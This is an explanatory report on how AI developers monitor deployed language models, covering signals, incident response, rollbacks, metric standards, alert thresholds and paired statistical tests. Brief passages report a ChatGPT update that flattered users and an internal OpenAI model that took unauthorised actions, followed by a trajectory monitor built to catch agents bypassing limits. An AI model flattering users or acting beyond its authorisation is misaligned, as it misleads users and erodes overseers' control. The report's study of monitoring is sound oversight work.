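# What AI developers monitor during incidents and rollbacks, and whether it reveals unexpected behaviour

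## What is monitored once an AI model is live, and what does rolling back mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It goes live when its developer releases it to users, for example in a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. From then on, the developer keeps measuring how quickly it responds, how often requests fail and whether people like the answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of a system in at least partial working operation as monitoring. The report argues that developers need monitoring because live use is far more varied than the controlled settings of pre-release tests, and because the same question can get a different answer each time.

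Sometimes measurements or complaints show that a change has made the system worse. Engineers call this a regression. A common quick remedy is a rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier version of its model, prompt, code or settings. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find a fault in her code. The application she types into gathers her question, the earlier turns of the conversation and a few settings, such as how long the model should reason before it replies. It puts a system prompt before these, containing standing instructions from the developer that users do not normally see. Routing software then picks a group of servers for the request. There, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next,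 a sampling step draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If the assistant has tools, its output may be a request to run a command or open a file. The application carries that out and returns the result to the model, which then generates more output.

Every part of this path can change while the model itself, the set of numbers that training produced, stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, its coding assistant, in the spring of 2026. In early March, engineers lowered the application's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month, they changed how it handled conversation history, and a bug made it discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. In April, they added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. To users, the assistant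 seemed less intelligent, forgot why it had done things and wrote worse code. Programs that used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected.

Changes on the server side can also affect a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers in August and September 2025 to three faults there. Routing software sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for very long documents. A wrong setting on one type of chip made improbable tokens likely, so a Thai word could appear in the middle of an English answer. A rewrite of the sampling code exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Tools also affect answers, since a model will answer differently if its search tool returns different pages.

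A model can also change while its name stays the same. In October 2026 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users two versions of a model called GPT-6 Luna, the first dated 7 October and the second 29 October. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the later version wrote shorter and less flattering answers and made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Because the name doesn't identify the version, a developer trying to find out why answers got worse on a particular day needs a record of which version of every part of the system handled each request.

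### Five kinds of signal

Developers can monitor five groups of signals along this path. The first, service metrics, shows whether the system is running. The other four cover what the model writes or does, or how people respond to it.

| Signal | Examples | What software can read alone | What takes a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | failed requests, response time, throughput | nearly all of it | how slow is too slow |
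| Output quality | correct answers, answer length, stray foreign characters | length, odd characters, answers that have a fixed key | whether an open-ended answer is true or useful |
| User reaction | thumbs up or down, written complaints, how much people use the product | the counts | what went wrong, and whether a popular answer was a good one |
| Safety flags | requests that a filter blocks, answers that it stops | the number of blocks | whether the filter blocked the right things |
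| Agent actions | commands run, files changed, data sent elsewhere | the log of actions | whether the actions served the user's instructions |

Service metrics are the oldest of the five and the easiest to automate. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring tools at Microsoft that collect processor load, response time and throughput in real time, and others that send a "heartbeat", a small test request sent only to check that the service responds.

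Output quality is harder to measure. Developers often use an offline evaluation, a fixed set of test tasks that they run on a model outside live use. One example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Luna's length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 between the two October versions, while its average answer shrank from 3,361 characters to 2,970. Unlike a character count, the score depends on someone's prior decision about what a good answer to a health question contains. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls such evaluations a "proxy" for how useful the model is to its users.

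Live traffic comes with no correct answers to check the model's output against. Chen and colleagues list three ways to catch bad answers automatically: ask the model to judge its own output, train a second model on examples that people have labelled, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. They consider none of the three cheap or fully effective. Human reviewers cannot keep pace with a busy service, and participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues were still asking how to divide the work between human and model judges. Privacy rules limit the options further. For example, Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback.

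Software can track user reaction by counting thumbs-down clicks each minute, but a click does not show whether the answer was false, rude or just slow to arrive. Safety flags are also hard to interpret. A filter can let harmful text through or block a harmless request, and a rise in blocks could come from more misuse or from a broken filter.

Agent actions are the newest kind of activity that developers monitor. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, step by step, and the whole sequence of its steps is a trajectory. Software can log each step, but working out what the steps add up to is a separate task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor built for that purpose. It reviews the trajectory as it grows, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether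 the alarm was false.

These five groups are based on where the data comes from. Rao and colleagues instead sort monitoring by the question it answers, into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Service metrics fall under operations, and most safety flags under security. Output quality falls under both functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and human factors, which includes the quality of what people receive. The table above has no group for large-scale impacts on society, which build up too slowly to set off an alarm on any one day.

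### Who gets a change, and which traffic to count

Developers rarely switch everyone to a new version at once. In a canary release, they first give the new version to a small share of traffic so they can catch faults before they spread. Anthropic does this as part of its ordinary checks. An A/B test also exposes a small number of users, but it has to show which version does better on chosen measures, not just whether anything broke. Developers randomly assign users to the new or old version, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version. OpenAI compares models this way on thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

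It also matters which traffic a measurement covers. A slice is a part of the traffic that the developer measures separately, such as one server pool, one country or all sessions that have been idle for an hour. Suppose 2% of all answers are bad, and then a pool that handles 1% of requests develops a fault and gives bad answers half the time. The overall rate rises only to about 2.5%, which could be mistaken for normal variation, while the rate in that pool's slice rises from 2% to 50%.

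### From the first sign to the review

An incident begins, for the developer, with detection. Someone complains, or a monitor fires. Chen and colleagues reproduce the ticket from one real monitor at Microsoft, which watches the calls that one service makes to the others it depends on. When more than 4% of those calls have failed within the last hour, the monitor flags the service as unhealthy and opens an incident of high severity. As a formula:

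failure rate = failed calls in the past 60 minutes ÷ all calls in the past 60 minutes

With 10,000 calls in the hour, the 401st failure sets it off. The ticket in the study lists calls that another service did not complete, requests that timed out, and log-ins that failed because an application's secret keys had expired. Software can recognise all of these by an error code or a missed deadline.

Now suppose the same service runs normally, but the model starts confidently giving wrong doses for a common medicine in 3,000 of those 10,000 calls. The server still returns text and the application displays it, so the monitor records each call as a success. The failure rate would be zero even if all 10,000 answers were wrong, and a threshold of 1% would not help because wrong answers are not counted as failures. Chen and colleagues call this kind of incident invalid inference, and it made up 14.5%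 of the serious cases they examined in depth.

The same kind of rule could catch wrong answers if something first marks them as wrong. This is easy for a few symptoms. After the episode of the stray Thai words, for example, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Those tests would miss a wrong dose, which the monitor could count only if something checked the answer against the correct dose.

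Triage, in which staff assign the incident to a team, follows detection. The ticket from the 4% monitor includes the name of the failing service, so it is easy to assign. A complaint that the assistant "got stupid" could belong to the application, routing, server or model team. Diagnosis is the search for the cause, through logs and settings. One symptom may have several possible causes; for strange output, Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse. Mitigation, which means stopping the harm, often runs alongside diagnosis because engineers under pressure will treat the symptom before they understand it. The last stage is the post-incident review, or postmortem, a written account of what failed, how it was discovered and what will change.

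Time to detect is the time between a fault first affecting users and a person or monitor registering it. Time to mitigate runs from detection until the harm stops, though some teams count from the start of the fault, which makes figures from different firms hard to compare. In the case of the ChatGPT update, OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, so detection took about three days. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took around 24 hours. Time to mitigate was therefore some hours if the prompt change counts as the end, or about two days if the full rollback does.

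Outsiders occasionally see part of the cycle. Anthropic's public status page *Model output quality* (2025) moves through the labels "investigating", "monitoring" and "resolved". On 12 September the company posted that it had found the root causes and deployed mitigations, and on 17 September it closed the incident and linked to its postmortem.

### Rollback and its neighbours

Rolling back, pulling and pausing differ in what happens to the faulty version and what users get in its place, but news reports use the terms almost interchangeably.

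A rollback puts a known earlier state back into service. It need not involve the model. Chen and colleagues separate deployment rollbacks, which restore earlier code or software libraries, from configuration rollbacks, which undo a change of settings. Rollbacks are useful because engineers can do them before they know the cause of a problem. Anthropic reverted a change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it could not reproduce its sampling bug on that model. However, users also lose any improvements the change made, and a rollback may be slow on a large service, as OpenAI's 24-hour rollback suggests.

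With a prompt patch, the developer leaves the model in place and rewrites its standing instructions. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix was one. The earlier prompt had told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", as Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found from leaked copies of the text. A patch is fast because it replaces a few sentences. The model that training produced is still running underneath, with whatever tendencies it has. (When engineers simply delete a line that they added last week, as Anthropic did with its length limit in April 2026, the prompt returns to an earlier version, and that is a rollback.)

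In a traffic shift, engineers send requests away from faulty servers to healthy ones, perhaps in another region, without changing the model or the prompt. The fault remains until someone repairs it. A shift can also go wrong, as on 29 August 2025, when a routine rebalancing of traffic at Anthropic turned a small problem into a large one by sending more requests to servers that should not have received them.

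In a pause, the developer suspends access to a model but intends to restore it. OpenAI did this in 2026 after a model built to work unattended for long periods, and used only by its own staff, took actions that nobody had authorised. The company wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added the trajectory monitor, and then restored access for a limited group. They returned to a changed model under closer monitoring, whereas a rollback would have given staff an older one.

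A withdrawal removes a live model with no plan to bring it back, so its users have to move to something else. A decision not to launch is different. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports such a decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The public had never had that model, so there was no public service to roll back and no live traffic from ordinary users to learn from.

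## How do developers choose which quantities to monitor?

Developers start choosing metrics by deciding what the system should do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, of which 37 are academic papers and 57 come from elsewhere, such as company blogs and tool documentation. In the process the review describes, a team defines the behaviour it expects, a baseline for comparison and an acceptable range before collecting data. Software now does much of the observing and detecting, but people still do most of the work of setting up the monitors. Data scientists, operations engineers, domain experts and managers all help decide what counts as acceptable.

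Developers often cannot measure the quantity they care about directly from their logs, so they monitor a proxy metric, which is a quantity they can measure and use in its place. Suppose a shop puts a model on its website to explain the refund rules and wants to know how many customers get the correct rule. Its logs record the length of each conversation, the share of customers who ask for a human, and clicks on a thumbs-down button, any of which could serve as a proxy. But a customer who gets a confident wrong answer may leave sooner without asking for a human, so conversation length and requests for a human could both seem to improve while the answers got worse.

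### Where the quantities come from

Engineers took service metrics such as delay and error rates from ordinary cloud software. Microsoft's rule of opening an incident when more than 4% of calls fail would work just as well for a payment service. Naveed and colleagues think these metrics remain important but can miss a decline in the model's behaviour.

Developers also take quantities from product analytics, the study of how people use a product. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies take up AI, describes commercial monitoring platforms that increasingly record each user's activity and feedback alongside costs, delays, quality scores and traces (step-by-step records of how the system handled a request). Usage figures show whether people return to a product, which no test of the model can show, but they are poor at showing why. If an agent passes every benchmark but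 its intended users abandon it, the platform shows only falling usage.

Developers can also keep using measures from their pre-launch tests. For example, OpenAI compares thumbs-up rates in its A/B tests and could also track them after launch. Test scores are harder to carry over because a fixed test has an answer key and a live question usually has none. A developer can rerun the fixed test on the live system every day. This would catch a broken server or a changed prompt if the test happens to use it, but the test wouldn't reflect changes in what users ask. Participants in workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left open which measurement methods could move from testing to live use and which would have to change.

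Under company safety frameworks, developers start with a harm and then choose something to measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, which OpenAI can test before release. After release, a developer needs a different quantity for the same harm, such as how many requests about pathogens a filter blocks. Flattery is not a tracked category, so OpenAI has to find a metric for it some other way.

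Developers sometimes choose what to monitor based on an earlier incident. Anthropic tests for unexpected characters because Thai words once appeared in English answers. Failures chosen this way are known to be possible, but someone has to have noticed them first. Rao and colleagues report a complaint from one of the NIST workshops that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. If so, developers are more likely to create a metric for a failure that made headlines than for one that affected more people but received less coverage.

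Finally, law and government policy can require monitoring directly. Rao and colleagues cite memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget, which includes continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies that use AI.

### What one default list contains

A team can also use existing metrics. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry, the data that running software sends out about itself, so that one dashboard can read the output of different tools that follow its conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines seven metrics. The application that calls the model records four of them, and the server that runs the model records the other three.

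| Metric | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.client.token.usage` | tokens in the input and in the output | application |
| `gen_ai.client.operation.duration` | time for one operation, such as a model call | application |
| `gen_ai.client.operation.time_to_first_chunk` | wait for the first piece of a streamed answer | application |
| `gen_ai.client.operation.time_per_output_chunk` | time per further piece | application |
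| `gen_ai.server.request.duration` | time the server takes over a request | server |
| `gen_ai.server.time_per_output_token` | time per token generated | server |
| `gen_ai.server.time_to_first_token` | wait for the first token | server |

Six of the seven metrics are durations and one is a count of tokens. None describes behaviour. An answer with the wrong medicine dose takes about as many tokens and seconds as one with the right dose. When a provider reports both the tokens it processed and the tokens it charges for, the metric must use the billable number, which suggests that the list is mainly for tracking costs.

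Token counts can still change when behaviour does. For example, Anthropic's lower reasoning effort and length cap in Claude Code probably reduced output tokens and response times. On a dashboard built from these seven metrics, those reductions would look like an efficiency gain.

Each measurement also has labels that a team can use to divide its traffic. The standard labels include the kind of operation, the provider, the server's address, the model the application requested and the model that responded. Comparing the last two would reveal whether one model was substituted for another. The standard labels for these metrics don't include the system prompt version or the reasoning setting, but a team can add its own labels.

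The conventions also suggest how to group durations into a histogram, a count of how many measurements fall into each range. The boundaries start at 0.01 seconds and double until they reach 81.92 seconds. These ranges suit chat answers, but an agent's run can also count as one operation, and a two-minute run and a twenty-minute run both fall in the top range.

OpenTelemetry also provides a way to record behaviour outside its metrics. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event, a single record of something that happened, for the result of an evaluation. The event can hold the name of the quality evaluated (for example "Relevance"), a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. OpenTelemetry does not produce the score, so the team has to supply a human or model evaluator and decide what to evaluate and on what scale. Because a score of 1 can mean "relevant"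 in one system and "not relevant" in another, the conventions provide for a label in words.

A team could therefore follow the whole standard and keep excellent records of delay and cost without recording whether any answer was right. Greptime (2026), a database company, dates the evaluation event to version 1.38 of the conventions and the streaming metrics to version 1.41, so the conventions had a place for quality scores before they had streaming metrics.

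The list is also changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), published on the site of TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for routing AI requests, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. The old page now holds only a notice confirming the move, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. The seven metrics above date from before the move. According to Wang, the new repository adds metrics for workflows, agents and tools. As of 21 August 2026, it had no official release and its conventions still had the status "Development", so teams don't yet have a settled standard list of metrics for agents.

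### What surveys of practice have found

Teams that deploy agents rely mainly on people to judge the agents' work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study run from April to November 2025, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, of which it kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Among the deployed systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Of the interviewed teams, 75% used no formal benchmark and instead improved their agents through A/B tests or expert feedback.

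The design of many of these systems makes human evaluation feasible. In 68% of them, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 52% mainly serve the organisation's own employees. When an expert reads an agent's draft before it is used, checking the output is already part of the expert's job. A public chatbot has no such reviewer, and many of its users may be unable to tell whether an answer is right because they asked about something they did not know.

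The choice of service metrics also depends on the use. Of 53 respondents who answered a question about delay, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, though delay was the main problem for teams building voice agents. The first-chunk timing in OpenTelemetry's list therefore probably matters little for most of these agents. The builders struggled most with reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time, which none of the seven metrics measures.

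*AlphaEval* (2026), which presents a benchmark built from companies' real requirements, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies. Of these, 17 had low confidence in their ability to tell whether a model update improved their product, 7 had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. With so few companies, a few different answers would change the proportions considerably, but the results fit with what Pan and colleagues heard in interviews. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent whose prompts and tests had been fitted to the old model's behaviour.

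Neither survey used a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and industry events, and they present their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. In the larger survey, 70% of the agents used off-the-shelf models without further training. Both surveys mostly concern companies that build products on models, so they provide little evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic monitor internally. Those companies' practices are known mainly from their incident reviews.

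Developers can find little proof that a particular monitor works. Naveed and colleagues counted 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 don't formally evaluate it, 24 test it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine test it in live production. Much of the evidence on monitoring generative AI consists of vendors' claims. The approaches also concentrate on the step where the model turns an input into an output, and no source in the review covers the whole system. Partial coverage can make it harder to find the cause of a problem. If an assistant looks up documents before it answers, for instance, a team that scores only the final answer can't tell whether the search found the wrong pages or the model misused the right ones.

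### Why the right quantity is often missing

A participant in one of the three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into gaps and obstacles. These are expert opinions, so they don't show how often each obstacle stops anyone, but several of the obstacles explain why a list like OpenTelemetry's looks the way it does.

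Developers rarely have correct answers to check a live system's output against, because labels may arrive late, be expensive or never exist. One agent in the study by Pan and colleagues prepares requests for insurance approval, and its developers can learn whether a request succeeded only after the insurer decides. When a model gives advice about a quarrel with a friend, there may never be a result that anyone could record. Even a team with a good measure needs a baseline from a time when the system worked acceptably, and workshop participants asked whether anyone had established one.

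Asking users for feedback takes little effort, but it gives a skewed sample. One participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. A rise in complaints may therefore mean that the AI's answers got worse or that the pop-up became more annoying.

The alternative is to grade answers, and grading costs money. Suppose a service gives one million answers a day and a person needs two minutes to check one. Checking a random 1% takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours of work every day. Now suppose the model gives some harmful kind of answer 50 times that day. Each of those answers has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the probability that the sample contains at least one is

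1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The team would spend 333 hours and still have a 61% chance of seeing none of the harmful answers. A model can grade far more answers than a person can, but each grade takes computation, and someone has to check that the model grades correctly. Participants thought long agent tasks were especially expensive to monitor because there is much more to read. One said that suppliers have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers want it enough to pay for it.

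Privacy limits which answers developers can grade. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave the recording of prompt and answer text off by default, and the documentation warns that this text is likely to contain sensitive information. Without a recording, a team can't go back and read what the model wrote during an incident. Teams that do record the text must decide, as Wang points out, how long to keep it, what to remove from it and who may read it. Anthropic, for example, limits its engineers' access to conversations.

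Developers can learn from conversations without having staff read them one by one. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio, for example, gives aggregated insights into how people use Claude. Anthropic describes a trade-off between privacy and granularity, since a finer breakdown of the data carries a greater risk of exposing someone. It also found that Clio could not establish for certain what a user intended. Removing names does not fully protect privacy, because the times and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify the person behind it. Aggregation is also most likely to hide rare, odd conversations, which are often the ones an investigator needs.

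These obstacles draw teams towards monitoring what they already log. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Token counts and durations come with every request and take almost no extra effort to collect, while measuring flattery requires a definition, a grader and permission to read the text. The effect is plausible, but the workshops didn't measure it. Participants also thought developers should look harder at what existing usage data shows about how people use these systems, which suggests that teams could still learn more from the data they already have.

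Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it for control. In the refund example, suppose the shop rewards its engineers for reducing the share of customers who ask for a human. The engineers could do this by making the answers clearer, but also by making the button for reaching a human harder to find. In the second case, the share would fall without the answers improving, and the shop could no longer rely on it as a warning sign.

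### What the law makes developers watch

Laws could correct for these pressures by specifying what developers must monitor, but the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do little of this. They are more specific about which failures developers must report and how quickly.

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to monitor. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. As of December 2026 that duty does not yet apply, but the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models do. Article 55 requires providers of those models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track, document and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a commitment to monitor models after release. It suggests methods such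 as user feedback, incident forms and rewards for people who find faults, but leaves much of the choice to the developer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting safety incidents but don't prescribe a list of live metrics to monitor. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

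A duty to report incidents puts some pressure on developers to monitor, since a developer that misses a disaster will have trouble explaining itself later. But California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for an incident the developer doesn't notice. Most failures in this field, such as weeks of worse code or an assistant that flatters users, are also well below what these laws count as an incident.

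The NIST report by Rao and colleagues does not fill the gap, because it documents problems and sets no requirements. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance. The remarks the report collected about compliance were mostly about what to monitor, and less about how to monitor it. One participant said many organisations do not check whether people use their models in ways the terms of service forbid, such as making sexual images of children. Another asked why anyone should trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

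## When is a change in a metric large enough to raise an alert?

An alert is a notice that monitoring software sends to staff when a metric meets a set condition. A developer sets that condition by choosing a threshold (the value that triggers the alert) and a time window (the period over which the software calculates the metric). In Microsoft's rule about failed calls, the threshold is 4% and the window is one hour. A lower threshold catches smaller faults but produces more false alarms. A longer window smooths out chance variation, but the alert may arrive later and stay on after engineers have fixed the fault.

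### Thresholds and windows

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in a workbook on keeping online services reliable, compares several alert rules for the same service. The service's target, or service-level objective (SLO), is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the team will tolerate. Google judges each rule by its precision (the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event), its recall (the share of significant events that produce an alert), how soon it fires, and how long it keeps firing after the problem is fixed.

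| The alert fires when | Delay in a total outage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.1% of requests fail over 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | it can fire 144 times a day while the service still meets its target |
| more than 0.1% fail over 36 hours | 2 minutes 10 seconds | it can keep firing for 36 hours after the repair |
| the failure rate stays above 0.1% for a full hour | 1 hour | one brief recovery restarts the clock |
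| more than 1.44% fail over both the last hour and the last 5 minutes | about 52 seconds | a steady 1% failure rate never sets it off |

The last rule is one of a set that Google recommends. Its one-hour window prevents an alert until enough requests have failed to matter, and its five-minute window stops the alert soon after the failures stop. Google adds rules with longer windows to catch slower faults, such as a steady 1% failure rate, which would use up the month's budget in three days. The fast rules page an engineer to respond at once, while the slowest open a ticket for the next working day.

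These rules work poorly for a service with little traffic. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure makes the hourly failure rate 10% and pages someone immediately. Google suggests sending artificial requests or monitoring several small services as one. Combining services reduces false alarms, but one service could then fail completely without setting off the alert.

### Chance variation in behaviour metrics

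Software can count every failed request, but developers usually estimate behaviour metrics from a sample of graded answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, and its developer grades 1,000 new answers each day. The daily score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Even when nothing is wrong, the score will be more than 2.5 points away from 80% on about one day in 20. The developer could avoid nearly all false alarms by alerting only when the score falls below 75%. But if the model's true accuracy then fell to 77%, the alert would go off on only about one day in 15.

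A developer can also set the threshold from the metric's recent history. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 model endpoints, the addresses through which other software reaches a provider's models. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens and compared new readings with the mean and spread over a window of 100 samples. They found 37 suspected changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers they could not share details. A shift in these probabilities is evidence that something in the system changed, but the answers may have become better, worse or neither.

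More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year for a single metric, and a hundred such metrics produce about five a day. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a method it describes as standard industry practice, which repeats a 5% test on a rolling window after every new observation. In simulated streams where nothing had changed, the method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one data set and 67% from another.

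Some tests stay valid however often the developer checks them. In one kind, the software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets with each new observation that quality has fallen. If quality hasn't fallen, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. Alerting when the stake reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the monitor. If quality has fallen, the stake tends to grow. Li's version, which allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm, raised one in about 3% of unchanged streams.

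This protection against false alarms requires more data or delays the alert. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulated a question-answering service and began adding prompts that its model could not answer at step 200. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. With false alarms held below 15%, the two monitors tested raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the classical statistical problem of detecting a change as quickly as possible while controlling false alarms.

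A monitor that rarely raises false alarms can still miss nearly every real fault. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines developers who release changes based on offline evaluations and check some of those releases with A/B tests. It proposes using the A/B test results to trigger a rollback, with a fixed limit on false alarms over the monitor's lifetime. In its simulation, 2.5% of runs had a false trigger, within the 5% limit. But in one simulated setting, a monitor of this general kind detected the fault in only 1.7% of runs.

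### Comparing two versions question by question

To check whether a change made a model worse, a developer can give the old and new versions the same questions, so that neither gets a harder set. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) at Amazon developed a test of this kind in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to check techniques that make models cheaper to run, some of which slightly change the model's calculations.

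The test sorts the questions into four groups. Both versions may be right, both may be wrong, the old one may be right and the new one wrong (a loss), or the old one may be wrong and the new one right (a gain). The test then ignores every question on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each remaining question is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses:

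p-value = Σ C(b + c, k) × (1/2)^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in b + c coin tosses. Suppose 20 answers flip. Fifteen losses and five gains give a p-value of 0.02, so a developer using a 5% limit would flag the new version. Twelve losses and eight gains give 0.25, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

In their main case study, Kübler and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, comparing the ordinary model with a version that stored and processed some intermediate results at lower numerical precision. The new version got 1,241 questions wrong that the ordinary model had answered correctly, and 1,042 right that the ordinary model had missed, for a net loss of 199 questions, or 0.79%. The p-value was 1.69e-05, or about 1 in 59,000. An engineer looking only at the scores might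 have dismissed the change, because the score stayed the same or rose on three of the six benchmarks. A rule that ignored drops of up to 2 points would also have missed it.

Some answers flip even when nothing important has changed. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original model with the same command, they got 163 losses and 168 gains, because tiny rounding differences can lead to different text. Four changes that should not affect accuracy, such as different hardware, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers. One compressed version flipped 8.7%, almost as many as the version in the case study, but its 1,095 losses were offset by 1,106 gains. An alert based on the number of flips would have flagged that version even though its accuracy had not fallen.

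Kübler and colleagues also claim that they can confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation with their tests. The claim rests on one run of a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell by 0.29 points on 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a drop as significant if any of the three p-values was below 5%, as two were in this run. Checking three p-values could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it stayed closer to 5% in their simulations.

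A developer could still miss a drop of 0.3 points. Under the paper's power formula, which gives the probability of detecting a real drop, a test of this size would detect a true drop of 0.29 points only about 65% of the time. Even a drop that is certainly real may be acceptable. According to the paper, a compressed model can be worth using despite some loss of accuracy if it runs faster.

### How many questions a test needs

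A developer can use the same power formula to plan a test. Let N be the number of questions, p the share that flip and d the true drop in accuracy. Scoring each loss as 1, each gain as −1 and every other question as 0 makes the average score equal to the measured drop. If the two versions are equally good, each question's score has a variance of p, and the average has a standard error of √(p/N).

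To limit false alarms to 5%, the developer raises an alert only if the measured drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Chance can also make the measured drop smaller than the true one. For an 80% probability of crossing the threshold, the true drop has to be another 0.842 standard errors above it:

d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(p/N)

Solving for N gives

N = p(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ d² ≈ 6.19p ÷ d²

If 10% of answers flip, detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 690 questions, while detecting a drop of 0.3 points takes about 69,000, a hundred times as many. For the 70-billion-parameter model, where 4.18% of answers flipped, detecting a true drop of 0.29 points 80% of the time would take about 31,000 questions, about 50% more than the researchers used.

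Developers can reduce this work by removing questions that almost never flip, since these provide little evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8-billion-parameter model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers. The model got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the lower-precision version had produced.

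The formula is approximate. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated tests of 500 questions for which a two-sided version of the formula predicted 80% power. The exact test typically achieved 76%. Kotawala also found that common sample-size calculators make it easy to test too few questions. In one example, users of three of the five tools could get 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028 if they wrongly adjusted a formula meant for separate samples.

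The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. That assumption fails if one version is worse mainly in a single subject, because many questions from that subject then give much the same information. For one pair of models, accounting for subjects raised Kotawala's estimate of the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. Continuous checking also requires more questions. On the same benchmark, a test that remained valid at every check needed about 2.15 times as many as a test run once.

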